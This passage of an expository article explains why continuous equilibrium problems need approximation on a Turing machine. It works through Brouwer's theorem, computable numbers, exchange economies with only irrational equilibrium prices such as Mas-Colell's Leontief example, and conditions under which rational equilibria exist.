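# Why continuous equilibrium problems need approximation on a Turing machine: irrational equilibria and approximate fixed points

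## Existence theorems and what a Turing machine can output

A market equilibrium is a set of prices at which buyers want no more of any good than there is to sell. General equilibrium theory, a branch of economics that goes back to Léon Walras in the 1870s, studies the prices of all goods at once, since a change in the price of bread also changes the demand for butter. The standard proofs that equilibrium prices exist rely on fixed-point theorems from topology, the best known of which is Brouwer's. These theorems concern continuous functions and real numbers, whereas a Turing machine, the usual mathematical model of a computer, handles only finite strings of symbols.

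An existence theorem can guarantee an equilibrium that a Turing machine cannot print in full. Even when a few whole numbers describe an economy completely, its only equilibrium prices may be irrational, meaning that they cannot be written as fractions of whole numbers. A program has to print something else, which must be defined carefully. The same difficulty arises outside markets. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, point out that games with three or more players can have only irrational Nash equilibria (combinations of strategies from which no single player gains by departing). Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, note that a linear differential equation with rational coefficients can have a solution that takes irrational values at rational times.

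### Brouwer's theorem

A fixed point of a function F is a point x with F(x) = x. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function from a nonempty compact convex set into itself has at least one fixed point. In ordinary n-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A cube meets both conditions, as does a simplex, which is a line segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. A continuous function from such a set into itself is called a Brouwer map.

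A function from a set to itself may have no fixed point if the set is unbounded or not convex, or if the function is not continuous. The function x + 1 moves every point of the number line, which is unbounded. A quarter turn moves every point of a circle, which is not convex. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function that sends everything below 1/2 to 1 and everything else to 0 has no fixed point because it jumps at 1/2.

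In one dimension, the proof that a fixed point exists is short. If a continuous function f maps the interval [0,1] into itself, then f(x) − x is at least 0 at x = 0 and at most 0 at x = 1, so it must equal zero at some x in the interval, and that x is a fixed point. This argument is not enough in higher dimensions, where the usual proof constructs an infinite sequence of nearly fixed points and picks out a convergent subsequence, but gives no general rule for finding that subsequence. Etessami and Yannakakis therefore call the proof nonconstructive, meaning that it shows a fixed point exists but not how to compute one.

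The function f(x) = 1/(1+x) maps [0,1] into itself, since its values there lie between 1/2 and 1, and its only fixed point in the interval is irrational. A fixed point satisfies x(1+x) = 1, or x² + x − 1 = 0, whose only root in the interval is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. To show that this root is irrational, suppose it equals a/b in lowest terms. Then a(a+b) = b², so any prime that divides b also divides a, which is impossible in lowest terms. Hence b = 1 and the root is a whole number, but no whole number satisfies x² + x = 1.

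Starting at 1 and applying f repeatedly gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8, 8/13 and so on. These rational numbers converge to the fixed point, but none of them equals it.

### What a Turing machine reads and writes

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine with finitely many internal states and a tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or none. At each step the machine scans one square. The symbol on it and the current state determine what the machine writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. In the modern version that Fono and colleagues use, the machine starts with a finite string of zeros and ones and, if it halts, outputs another finite string.

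Finite strings can encode whole numbers, and pairs of whole numbers can encode fractions. Etessami and Yannakakis follow the field's convention of writing a rational number as a numerator and a denominator in binary. The size of the number is the total number of bits in both. For example, 3/8 is written as 11 and 1000, so its size is six bits.

The size of an input is the number of bits needed to write it down, so the number one million has size 20. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of its input. A program that reads a whole number N and counts up to it does not run in polynomial time, since an input of L bits can require about 2^L steps. An error tolerance of 2^-100 takes only about a hundred bits to write down, so a polynomial-time algorithm that takes the tolerance as part of its input must reach that accuracy in a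 number of steps polynomial in the input size, not in 2^100.

Real numbers need a different treatment, because most of them have no finite code. A real number x is computable if some Turing machine, given any whole number n, prints a rational number within 2^-n of x. The square root of 2 is computable because a machine can find the largest whole number m with m² ≤ 2·4^n and print m/2^n. For n = 3 the bound is 128, so m is 11, and the output 11/8 = 1.375 is within 1/8 of √2 = 1.41421.... For n = 10 the output is 1448/1024, which is correct to three decimal places. The computation is also fast, since repeatedly halving the search range finds m in about n rounds.

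Every output of this machine is a rational number, so none equals √2. A finite program can still approximate √2 to any requested accuracy. The definition of a computable number requires only a nearby rational number for each n, so √2 is computable even though it is irrational. Turing showed that π, e and all real algebraic numbers are computable. An algebraic number is a root of a nonzero polynomial with integer coefficients, so his result covers √2 and the fixed point (√5 − 1)/2.

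Turing originally defined a number as computable if a machine can keep writing its binary digits forever. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, explain that this definition and the one by approximations cover the same numbers, but that no algorithm can turn approximations into digits in every case. Suppose the approximations to some number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. An algorithm can't settle the first binary digit until a later approximation shows that the number is below or above 1/2, which never happens if the number is exactly 1/2.

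The same problem arises in testing whether two computable numbers are equal. If they differ, enough precision will eventually show it, but if they are equal, no finite precision proves it. Avigad and Brattka recount that the French mathematician Émile Borel had noticed this by about 1912. A machine can therefore sometimes rule out that x is a fixed point using only approximations of x and F(x), but it can never confirm that x is one this way.

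Some real numbers are not computable. One can list all Turing machines, and therefore all computable numbers, but no list contains every real number. Turing also defined a particular number that no machine computes, based on which machines print digits forever.

### The exchange economy

Walras described an economy by a system of simultaneous equations, one for each market, and argued informally that a solution would always exist. In the Econometric Society's account, prices rise in markets with too much demand and fall in the others, and the economy gradually reaches equilibrium. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, observed that Walras had given no conclusive argument that the equations have a solution. The statistician Abraham Wald proved existence for a limited range of models in the 1930s. According to Wilkins (2018), in *Fixed Point Theorems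 and Economic Equilibria*, the first published proofs using fixed-point theorems came in 1954, from Arrow and Debreu and from Lionel McKenzie.

An exchange economy is the Arrow-Debreu model without the firms that produce goods. Each trader starts with an endowment, which is a stock of each good, and has preferences over bundles of goods. All traders face the same prices. A trader's demand is the best bundle the trader can buy with the proceeds from selling the endowment at those prices. The excess demand for good i at prices p, written z_i(p), is the total demand for that good minus its total endowment.

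Suppose one trader owns a ton of apples and spends half her income on apples and half on bread. Another owns a ton of bread and spends a third of his income on apples and the rest on bread. Write p for the price of a ton of apples and q for the price of a ton of bread. The apple owner has an income of p and buys half a ton of apples. The bread owner has an income of q and buys q/(3p) tons of apples. Since there is one ton of apples, the excess demand for them is q/(3p) − 1/2. The same reasoning gives p/(2q) − 1/3 for bread. Both are zero when q/p = 3/2.

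Only the ratio of the prices matters in this example, as in every exchange economy. If all prices double, each trader's income and the cost of every bundle also double, so each trader can afford the same bundles and makes the same choice. We can therefore divide all prices by their sum and consider only lists of nonnegative prices that add up to 1, which gives p = 2/5 and q = 3/5 in the example. The set of all such lists of n prices is a simplex, which is compact and convex, as Brouwer's theorem requires.

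A trader who always wants more of something spends all their income, so the value of the bundle they buy equals the value of the endowment they sell. Summing over all traders shows that the total value of excess demand is zero at every price list, including those far from equilibrium. This is Walras's law, Σ_i p_i z_i(p) = 0. In the example, the value of excess demand is q/3 − p/2 for apples and p/2 − q/3 for bread, which sum to zero for any p and q.

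An Arrow-Debreu equilibrium of the exchange economy consists of prices and bundles such that each trader buys a best affordable bundle and total demand does not exceed supply for any good. In terms of excess demand, z_i(p) ≤ 0 for every good i, and p_i = 0 whenever z_i(p) < 0. Arrow and Debreu allowed the inequality because some goods may be free: excess supply pushes a price down, but not below zero.

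An equilibrium of this kind may not exist without some assumptions about the traders. *(Non)-Existence of Walrasian Equilibrium* (Border 2000) gives an example of an economy without one, with two traders and two goods, x and y. The first trader values only the total x + y and owns one unit of x. The second wants the two goods in equal amounts and owns two units of x and one of y. If either price is zero, the first trader wants an unlimited amount of the free good. If both prices are positive, the second trader wants and can afford more than one unit of each good, but only one unit of y exists. The first existence theorem of Arrow and Debreu excludes this case by requiring, roughly, that every trader start with a positive amount of every good. The theorem also requires preferences to be continuous and convex, where convexity means roughly that traders like mixtures of bundles.

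### From fixed points to equilibrium prices

Suppose now that the excess demands z_i are continuous functions on the price simplex and obey Walras's law. Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, uses the following map from prices to prices:

F_i(p) = (p_i + max(0, z_i(p))) / (1 + Σ_k max(0, z_k(p)))

The numerator is the old price plus any excess demand for that good. Since the old prices sum to 1, the denominator equals the sum of the numerators, so the new prices are nonnegative and also sum to 1. In the apple and bread economy, at prices (1/2, 1/2), apples have an excess supply of 1/6 of a ton and bread has an excess demand of 1/6 of a ton. The map sends these prices to (3/7, 4/7), which is closer to the equilibrium (2/5, 3/5).

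Starr (2011), in *Existence of general equilibrium in an economy with an excess demand function*, interprets a close relative of this map as an auctioneer raising the relative prices of goods in excess demand. This resembles Walras's groping, but the existence proof does not depend on where repeated adjustment leads. It needs only that F is continuous and maps the simplex into itself, and Brouwer's theorem then gives a price list p with F(p) = p. Yannakakis notes that, for Brouwer maps in general, applying the map repeatedly is not guaranteed to reach a fixed point.

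It remains to show that this p is an equilibrium. Write s for the sum Σ_k max(0, z_k(p)). Multiplying the equation F_i(p) = p_i by the denominator 1 + s and cancelling p_i on both sides leaves, for every good i,

s · p_i = max(0, z_i(p)).

Multiplying both sides by z_i(p) and summing over all goods turns the left side into s · Σ_i p_i z_i(p), which is zero by Walras's law. Each term on the right is z_i(p)² if z_i(p) is positive and zero otherwise. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so no good is in excess demand.

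By Walras's law, the terms p_i z_i(p) sum to zero. None of them is positive, so each is zero, and any good with a positive price has zero excess demand, so p is an equilibrium. Conversely, if p is an equilibrium, then every max(0, z_i(p)) is zero and the formula returns p unchanged. The fixed points of F are therefore exactly the equilibrium price lists.

Without Walras's law the argument would fail. If the excess demand for every good equaled its price, the map would raise all prices in the same proportion and the rescaling would undo the change. Every price list would then be a fixed point without being an equilibrium. The crucial step, as Wilkins puts it, is that at a fixed point where some good is in excess demand, every good with a positive price must be in excess demand. The total value of excess demand is then positive, which contradicts the budget constraints.

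The assumption that excess demand is continuous on the whole simplex is often false. In the example, the bread owner's demand for apples, q/(3p), grows without limit as the price of apples approaches zero. Wilkins fixes this by capping how much of each good a trader may buy. If the cap is above the total supply, no trader reaches it when total demand is at most total supply, and it doesn't affect anyone's choice at an equilibrium. Traders who reach the cap at other prices may leave some income unspent, so Walras's law weakens to Σ_i p_i z_i(p) ≤ 0, but the proof still works because a sum of squares that is at most zero must be zero. *Existence of Equilibrium Prices* (Tonin, 2018) instead applies Brouwer's theorem to a trimmed simplex that contains no zero prices.

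Brouwer's theorem thus yields equilibrium prices, and the implication also runs backwards. Yannakakis notes that one can turn any Brouwer map into an economy whose equilibria correspond to the fixed points of the map. For a map f on the price simplex, one way is to set

z(p) = f(p) − λ(p) · p, with λ(p) = Σ_i p_i f_i(p) / Σ_i p_i².

The factor λ(p) makes Walras's law hold. At an equilibrium, f_i(p) equals λ(p) · p_i for every good with a positive price and zero for every free good. So f(p) is a multiple of p, and since both sum to 1, they are equal. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that essentially any function that meets the standard conditions is the excess demand of some set of traders with suitable preferences, so functions of this kind could, at least in principle, come from real preferences. Finding market equilibria in general is therefore about as hard as finding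 fixed points, and whatever prevents a machine from printing one can also prevent it from printing the other.

Three obstacles can prevent a program from printing the equilibrium prices that the existence theorem guarantees. An economy with whole-number data may have no rational equilibrium, so no fractions the program prints can be exact. An exact description in another form, such as a polynomial with the equilibrium price as a root, may exist but be too long to use. Finally, some Brouwer maps that a machine can evaluate to any accuracy have no computable fixed point, which means that no machine can approximate any one of their fixed points to every requested precision.

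## Exchange economies whose only equilibrium prices are irrational

The first of these obstacles appears even with two traders and two goods. In economy A, both traders get utility √x + √y from x units of good 1 and y units of good 2. Utility is a number that is higher for bundles the trader likes better. One trader starts with one unit of good 1 (endowment (1, 0)), and the other starts with two units of good 2 (endowment (0, 2)).

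Only the ratio of the prices matters, so let good 2 cost 1 and good 1 cost r. A trader does best when the last bit of money spent on either good adds the same utility. An extra unit of good 1 adds utility at the rate 1/(2√x) and costs r, while an extra unit of good 2 adds utility at the rate 1/(2√y) and costs 1. Equal utility per unit of money therefore requires r√x = √y, or y = r²x. A trader with income m also has to satisfy the budget rx + y = m, which gives

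x = m / (r(1 + r)) and y = rm / (1 + r).

The first trader sells one unit of good 1 for r, and the second sells two units of good 2 for 2. Together they have an income of r + 2 and demand (r + 2)/(r(1 + r)) units of good 1. Only one unit exists, so the excess demand for good 1 is

(r + 2)/(r(1 + r)) − 1 = (2 − r²)/(r(1 + r)).

The excess demand for good 1 is zero only when r² = 2, so r = √2. The excess demand for good 2 is (r² − 2)/(1 + r), which is zero at the same ratio. Neither good can be free, because both traders always want more of each good and would demand an unlimited amount of a free one. The equilibrium price ratio is therefore unique, and since √2 is irrational, the two prices cannot both be rational. At this ratio, the first trader ends up with about 0.414 units of good 1 and 0.828 of good 2, and the second gets the remaining 0.586 and 1.172.

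The zeros in the endowments do not cause the irrationality. Both traders divide their income between the goods in the same way, so total demand depends only on their combined income. If each trader owned half a unit of good 1 and one unit of good 2, the equilibrium ratio would still be √2, and the economy would meet Arrow and Debreu's requirement that every trader own some of every good. Economy B also has only irrational equilibrium prices, although its utility functions contain no square roots.

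### Three traders who want fixed proportions

A cook who makes each sandwich from one slice of cheese and two slices of bread gets no benefit from extra cheese alone. With x slices of cheese and y of bread, the cook's utility is min(x, y/2), the number of sandwiches. Economists call this a Leontief utility.

Economy B has three such traders. With each unit of good 1, the first wants one unit of good 2, the second wants two, and the third wants three. The prices are again r and 1, and each trader buys a number of sets equal to their income divided by the price of one set. The second trader, for example, has an income of 12 and pays r + 2 for a set, so they buy 12/(r + 2) sets.

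| Trader | Utility | Endowment | Income | Demand for good 1 | Demand for good 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(x, y) | (0, 3) | 3 | 3/(r + 1) | 3/(r + 1) |
| 2 | min(x, y/2) | (0, 12) | 12 | 12/(r + 2) | 24/(r + 2) |
| 3 | min(x, y/3) | (7, 0) | 7r | 7r/(r + 3) | 21r/(r + 3) |

There are seven units of good 1, all of them owned by the third trader, who keeps 7r/(r + 3) and sells the other 21/(r + 3). The market for good 1 clears when the first two traders buy exactly that amount. Dividing by 3 gives

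1/(r + 1) + 4/(r + 2) = 7/(r + 3).

Multiplying out the denominators gives 5r² + 21r + 18 = 7r² + 21r + 14, so r² = 2 and again r = √2.

At this ratio the three traders demand 3√2 − 3, 12 − 6√2 and 3√2 − 2 units of good 1. The square roots cancel and the sum is 7, which equals the supply. Their demands for good 2 are one, two and three times as large, namely 3√2 − 3, 24 − 12√2 and 9√2 − 6. These add up to the supply of 15, so both markets clear.

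The case where one good is free needs a separate check, because these traders don't want unlimited amounts of one good alone. If good 1 were free, the first trader would want three units of it and the second six, but only seven exist. If good 2 were free, the third trader would keep all seven units of good 1 and want 21 units of good 2, but only 15 exist. So √2 is the only equilibrium price ratio. If a program printed 7/5 instead, that ratio would leave an excess demand of about 0.007 units of good 1, and every other fraction would also leave some imbalance.

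### How market clearing leads to a polynomial

Suppose a trader wants a units of good 1 with every b units of good 2, and owns v units of good 1 and w of good 2. The trader's income is vr + w and a set costs ar + b, so the trader buys (vr + w)/(ar + b) sets. Both income and cost are linear in the price, and demand is a ratio of the two. Subtracting the endowment from the demand for good 1 gives the amount the trader wants to buy on balance:

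a(vr + w)/(ar + b) − v = (aw − bv)/(ar + b).

The numerator, which we call c, no longer contains r. It is positive for a net buyer of good 1 and negative for a net seller. In economy B, the three values of c are 3, 12 and −21.

With n traders, the market for good 1 clears when the terms c_i/(a_i r + b_i) sum to zero. Multiplying by all the denominators turns each term into a product of n − 1 linear factors, so r must be a root of a polynomial of degree at most n − 1 with whole-number coefficients. With three traders, the equation can be quadratic, as in economy B.

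Two traders give the linear equation

c_1(a_2 r + b_2) + c_2(a_1 r + b_1) = 0.

If the equation has exactly one positive solution, that solution is rational. If every r satisfies it, then every rational r does too. If no positive r satisfies it, any equilibrium must have a free good, so the prices are (0, 1) or (1, 0). For instance, without the second trader, economy B has so much of good 1 that the good's price falls to zero. An economy with two fixed-proportion traders and two goods therefore has a rational equilibrium if it has any, so a two-good example with only irrational equilibria needs at least three such traders.

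A fourth trader can produce a cube root. Let four traders want one unit of good 1 with one, two, three and four units of good 2, and let their endowments be (0, 2), (10, 0), (0, 58) and (11, 0). The market clears when

2/(r + 1) − 20/(r + 2) + 58/(r + 3) − 44/(r + 4) = 0,

which simplifies to r³ = 2. The endowments come from working backwards. One writes (2 − r³)/((r + 1)(r + 2)(r + 3)(r + 4)) as a sum of four simple fractions, multiplies by 4 to get whole numbers, and gives each trader an endowment with the matching value of c. The same method turns other polynomials into market-clearing conditions, with more traders for higher degrees.

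With more goods, fixed-proportion traders can represent whole systems of equations. *Leontief Exchange Markets Can Solve Multivariate Polynomial Equations* (Garg, Mehta and colleagues, 2014) shows how to convert any system of polynomial equations whose unknowns lie in a closed, bounded region of positive numbers into a market. The market has one good for each unknown, plus some auxiliary goods, and the equilibrium prices of the goods representing unknowns correspond one to one with the solutions of the system.

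The construction uses small groups of traders who, at equilibrium, trade only within their own group. Each group enforces one relation between prices, such as an equality, a linear formula or a product. To make the price of good a equal the product of the prices of b and c, the group includes a trader who owns one unit of a and wants only c. The other traders in the group leave him an amount of c equal to the price of b. He spends the whole price of a on this amount, which costs the price of b times the price of c. The hard part is choosing the other traders so that they leave exactly this amount, because the price of b isn't known in advance.

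### Mas-Colell's example

Irrational equilibria first came up in this literature as an obstacle to an algorithm. *A Finite Algorithm for the Linear Exchange Model* (Eaves, 1975) shows how to compute an exact equilibrium in finitely many steps when all traders have linear utilities, meaning that each unit of a good adds the same utility however much the trader already has. Eaves could not make the method work at first, and asked the mathematician David Gale whether rational data guarantee a rational equilibrium in this case. Gale proved that they do, and Eaves credited the paper's success to that proof.

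*A Complementary Pivot Algorithm for Market Equilibrium under Separable, Piecewise-Linear Concave Utilities* (Garg, Mehta and colleagues, 2015) recounts that Eaves ended his 1975 report with the hope of extending his method to piecewise-linear concave utilities, which are made of linear pieces and rise more slowly as the trader gets more. These can approximate any concave utility as closely as one likes, so the extension would have covered most economies of interest. In the 1976 journal version, Eaves replaced that sentence with a report that the economist Andreu Mas-Colell had sent him an economy with rational data, three traders and two goods that had only irrational equilibria. Its traders had Leontief utilities, which are piecewise linear and concave, and Eaves concluded that his algorithm could not solve this class of economies.

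Elken (1977), in *The Computation of Economic Equilibria by Path Methods*, printed Mas-Colell's example. Each of the three traders owns one unit of each good, and every equilibrium price list is a multiple of (1 + √3, 1). Ye (2005), in *A Note on Exchange Market Equilibria with Leontief's Utility*, gives a version adapted from Eaves in which the traders want good 1 and good 2 in the proportions 2:1, 1:2 and 5:4. With one unit of each good per trader, the values of c for these proportions are 1, −1 and 1, so the market clears when

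1/(2r + 1) − 1/(r + 2) + 1/(5r + 4) = 0.

This simplifies to r² − 2r − 2 = 0, whose only positive root is 1 + √3, the ratio that Elken reported. Every trader in this economy owns some of both goods, so Arrow and Debreu's first theorem applies directly.

Elken concluded that no finite algorithm could solve such economies exactly. This is right for any algorithm that computes prices by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing the data, because these operations on rational numbers give rational results. This reasoning does not rule out an exact answer in another form, such as the equation r² − 2r − 2 = 0.

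Garg's later *Market Equilibrium under Piecewise Leontief Concave Utilities* extends the example to traders who get diminishing utility from additional goods. One such trader gets one unit of utility from a first sandwich of two slices of bread and one of cheese, but needs twice as much of both for each further unit. The paper's theorem states that all equilibria of an exchange market with such traders can be irrational even when all the data are rational. Mas-Colell's economy is already an example, because ordinary fixed-proportion traders are the special case in which utility never diminishes. Garg traces the irrationality to the budget equation, in which an unknown amount of utility multiplies an unknown price.

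Production can also force equilibrium prices to be irrational, even when all traders have linear utilities. *On Computability of Equilibria in Markets with Production (2013)* describes a market with three traders and one firm, which uses inputs in fixed proportions, two units of good 1 and one unit of good 2 for each unit of good 3. If good 1 costs 1, the price q of good 2 must satisfy q² + 2q − 2 = 0, so q = √3 − 1.

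### Economies with rational equilibria

In several large classes of economies, rational data do guarantee a rational equilibrium. The proofs use the fact that if a system of linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients has a solution in nonnegative real numbers, it also has a rational one. The solutions form a region with flat sides and at least one corner. Finding a corner means solving linear equations, which takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so its coordinates are rational.

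The equilibrium conditions are not linear in prices and quantities, since what a trader spends on a good is the product of the two, and both are unknown. With linear utilities, one can avoid this product by using the money each trader spends on each good as an unknown in place of the quantity. The total spent on a good must equal its price times its supply, and the total a trader spends must equal the value of the trader's endowment. Both conditions are linear because supplies and endowments are known.

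The remaining condition is that traders buy only what gives them the most utility for their money. If good j adds U_j units of utility per unit, then one unit of utility from it costs p_j/U_j. Once we know which goods each trader buys, the condition is that p_j/U_j is equal for those goods and no lower for any other good. This too is linear in the prices, so the remaining problem is a linear system.

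Suppose, for example, that one trader owns two units of good 1 and has utility x + 3y, and another owns three units of good 2 and has utility 2x + y. We guess that each buys only the other's good. The first trader then spends 2p_1 on all three units of good 2, which cost 3p_2, so p_1/p_2 = 3/2. At these prices both traders do prefer the other's good, so the guess is right. A wrong guess leads to a contradiction. If the second trader bought both goods, both would have to give that trader the same utility per unit of money, so p_1/p_2 would be 2. The first trader could then afford four units of good 2, but only three exist.

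Trying every guess would take too long in a large economy. Eaves used Carlton Lemke's algorithm for linear complementarity problems, in which nonnegative unknowns come in pairs, linear equations connect them, and at least one member of each pair must be zero. In the market, one member of a pair can be the money a trader spends on a good, and the other the extra cost of getting utility from that good instead of from the trader's best buy. Lemke's algorithm moves between corners of a region with flat sides, so any solution it reaches is a corner and therefore rational. If a linear complementarity problem with rational data has a solution, it has a rational one. Mas-Colell's example stopped Eaves because no such problem can represent an economy with only irrational equilibria.

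The bread and apple traders from the introduction fit the same pattern. They spend fixed fractions of their income on each good, so the money each trader spends on a good is a known fraction of the value of the trader's endowment, which is linear in the prices. In economy A, however, the ratio of a trader's spending on good 1 to spending on good 2 is 1/r, which depends on the prices, so a product of unknowns remains.

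Linear utilities are restrictive, because a tenth loaf of bread is rarely worth as much as the first. *Separable* piecewise-linear concave utilities allow for this. A trader's utility is a sum with one term for each good, and each term rises in straight segments that become less steep as the trader gets more of that good. Vazirani and Yannakakis (2011) proved in *Market Equilibrium under Separable, Piecewise-Linear, Concave Utilities* that if such a market has an equilibrium, it has a rational one that can be written in polynomially many bits. Nikhil Devanur and Ravi Kannan independently proved the rationality result.

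At given prices, a trader in such a market ranks all segments by utility per unit of money. The trader buys the best segments in full, spends the remaining money on segments that tie at the cutoff, and buys nothing from the rest. Suppose we guess which segments fall into each group. The cost of a full segment is then linear in the price, as two loaves cost twice the price of one. The money spent on a segment at the cutoff is an unknown with a linear upper limit. Vazirani and Yannakakis showed that the remaining conditions then form a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. If the guess matches an equilibrium, the program's optimal solution gives the equilibrium prices.

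The guarantee covers at least one equilibrium, but not necessarily all of them. When a whole interval of price ratios clears the market, most of them are irrational, but a program only has to print one rational ratio. The guarantee also applies only if an equilibrium exists. Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems whose positive answers have short, quickly checkable proofs.

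Separability excludes both complements, such as bread and butter, and substitutes, such as bread and bagels at breakfast, where eating one reduces the appetite for the other. Garg, Mehta and Vazirani, in *Dichotomies in Equilibrium Computation, and Complementary Pivot Algorithms*, extend the guarantee to "Leontief-free" utilities, which allow some substitutes of this kind. In these utilities, several goods can contribute to the same segment, up to a shared cap on the utility from that segment. If the data are rational and mild conditions ensure that an equilibrium exists, then a rational equilibrium exists. The guarantee does not cover every utility with such substitutes, and Garg, Mehta and Vazirani give an example outside their class with an irrational equilibrium.

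The linear argument still works for these utilities. If a segment can provide at most L units of utility and the best buy on it is good j, filling the segment costs L · p_j/U_j, where U_j is the utility per unit of good j on that segment. If two goods tie as best buys, any mixture of them costs the same, so the total is still linear in the prices.

This argument fails when a trader wants goods in fixed proportions. Suppose a trader wants a units of good 1 with every b units of good 2, and spends m_1 and m_2 on them. The quantities m_1/p_1 and m_2/p_2 must be in the ratio a to b, so b · m_1 · p_2 = a · m_2 · p_1. Each side multiplies an unknown amount of money by an unknown price, even when we know which goods the trader buys. Garg, Mehta and Vazirani note that adding even one fixed-proportion requirement to a Leontief-free utility can lead to irrational equilibria.

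### How ownership can restore rationality

Whether an exchange economy has a rational equilibrium depends on who owns the goods as well as on the traders' preferences. Ye found that an economy of fixed-proportion traders has a rational equilibrium if each trader owns the entire supply of a different good and wants a positive amount of every good. Economists call this a pairing economy.

Let trader i own the only unit of good i and need a_ij units of good j for each unit of utility, and let u_i be the trader's utility at equilibrium. The conditions are

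Σ_i a_ij u_i = 1 for every good j with a positive price, and

u_i Σ_j a_ij p_j = p_i for every trader i.

The first condition is that the market clears, and the second is that spending equals income. A free good may be in excess supply, and its owner has no income and gets no utility.

Only the second condition contains products of unknowns, and one can solve the two in turn. Once we know which goods have positive prices, the clearing conditions form a linear system in the utilities alone, and this system has a rational solution. Substituting that solution into the budget equations makes them linear in the prices. When the clearing conditions hold, adding up all the budget equations gives the same total on both sides, so the equations are dependent and have a nonzero solution. Ye uses a theorem about positive matrices to show that the prices in this solution can all be positive, and proves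 that the size of the equilibrium is bounded in terms of the size of the data.

In economy B, this two-step method fails because there are more traders than goods. If u_1, u_2 and u_3 are the traders' utilities, the markets clear when u_1 + u_2 + u_3 = 7 and u_1 + 2u_2 + 3u_3 = 15. These equations leave one utility undetermined. Writing t for u_3 gives u_1 = t − 1 and u_2 = 8 − 2t, and only the budgets can determine t. The first and third budgets are (t − 1)(r + 1) = 3 and t(r + 3) = 7r, in which t multiplies r. Eliminating t gives r² = 2. A rational t can clear both markets, but then no price ratio balances all three budgets.

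Ye extended the result to every fixed-proportion economy in which no two traders own the same good, since one can replace a trader who owns several goods with otherwise identical traders who own one each. If two traders own the same good, treating their supplies as separate goods might give that good two different prices.

Ye gives an example with three traders and three goods, in which everyone wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts. If each trader has one unit of money to spend and there is one unit of each good, the price of good 1 is 3(√3 − 1). If each trader instead owns one of the goods, one equilibrium has the prices 7/23, 221/460 and 99/460. These are rational, but good 2 costs more than twice as much as good 3, and nobody would pay the higher price if the two were the same good.

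Codenotti, Saberi and colleagues show in *Leontief Economies Encode Nonzero Sum Two-Player Games* how to turn any two-player game with positive payoffs into a pairing economy whose equilibria correspond one to one with the game's Nash equilibria. The boundary between rational and irrational equilibria in markets therefore resembles the one in games, where two players with rational payoffs always have a rational Nash equilibrium but three may have only irrational ones.

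They also give a pairing economy with no equilibrium, which is possible when traders do not want every good. Trader 1 wants only good 1, which trader 1 owns. Trader 2 wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, and trader 3 wants two units of good 2 with each unit of good 3. Good 1 cannot be free, since trader 1 would want an unlimited amount of it. At any positive price trader 1 keeps the whole unit, leaving none for trader 2. Trader 2 would demand some of good 1 with any income, so trader 2's income must be zero, which means good 2 is free. If good 3 has a positive price, trader 3 wants two units of good 2, but only one exists. If good 3 is also free, trader 3 wants unlimited amounts of both.

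### A general method for proving rationality

For decades, each new class of economies needed its own proof that rational equilibria exist. A common approach was to find a suitable linear complementarity problem and show that Lemke's algorithm would reach a solution rather than end on an unbounded edge. *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) replaces much of this work with a reusable component.

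Their method starts from the map F used in a fixed-point proof of existence. If F uses only addition, subtraction, maxima, minima and multiplication by rational constants, it is piecewise linear, which means that its domain splits into finitely many regions with flat sides and F is linear on each. A Brouwer map of this kind has a fixed point in some region. Once that region is known, F(x) = x is a linear system, as with the market conditions above. Its coefficients are rational, so F has a rational fixed point.

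Such a map is hard to build for a market because it must represent each trader's choice of the best bundle they can afford. Vazirani and Yannakakis had considered this approach but did not see how to carry the piecewise linearity of the utilities over to the map. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues solve the problem with what they call a linear-OPT-gate, a piece of a piecewise-linear map that solves an optimisation problem whenever the whole map is at a fixed point. Its output can be wrong elsewhere, but only fixed points matter.

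The gate can minimise a convex function over a bounded region defined by linear inequalities if the function's slope is piecewise linear. This includes all linear programs and many problems with quadratic objectives. An existence proof that uses only such problems also shows that a rational solution exists and that finding one is in PPAD, a class of problems that path-following can solve.

For markets, the method recovers the known results on linear, separable piecewise-linear and Leontief-free utilities, usually with simpler proofs. It also covers a new class of markets, where the input describes traders' separable piecewise-linear utilities by a small circuit instead of a list of segments. These utilities can have far too many segments to list, but a rational equilibrium still exists.

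The linear gate cannot multiply two unknowns. An earlier gate by some of the same researchers can, and it applies to a wider range of markets, but the fixed points of the resulting maps may be irrational. No improvement to the linear gate could extend it to all fixed-proportion traders, because economy B and Mas-Colell's example have no rational equilibrium.

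## Why exact symbolic answers do not solve the problem

The equilibrium price ratio of economies A and B is √2. This number is irrational, but a program could print a short, exact description of it, such as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2", instead of an approximation.

### Describing a number by its polynomial

Programs usually encode an algebraic number as a polynomial with integer coefficients and an interval with rational endpoints that contains exactly one of the polynomial's roots, the number itself. *Computations with one and two real algebraic numbers* calls this the isolating-interval representation. For √2, a program prints the coefficients 1, 0 and −2 and the endpoints 1 and 2. The interval is necessary because −√2 is a root of the same polynomial. The price ratio 1 + √3 in Mas-Colell's example is the root of x² − 2x − 2 between 2 and 3.

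A machine can check that an interval contains exactly one root by computing a Sturm sequence. The sequence starts with the polynomial and its derivative, and each later term is the remainder from dividing the second-to-last term by the last, with its sign reversed. For x² − 2 the sequence is x² − 2, 2x, 2. At x = 1 the values are −1, 2 and 2, so the sign changes once. At x = 2 they are 2, 4 and 2, so the sign never changes. The number of roots between 1 and 2 is the difference between these two counts, which is one.

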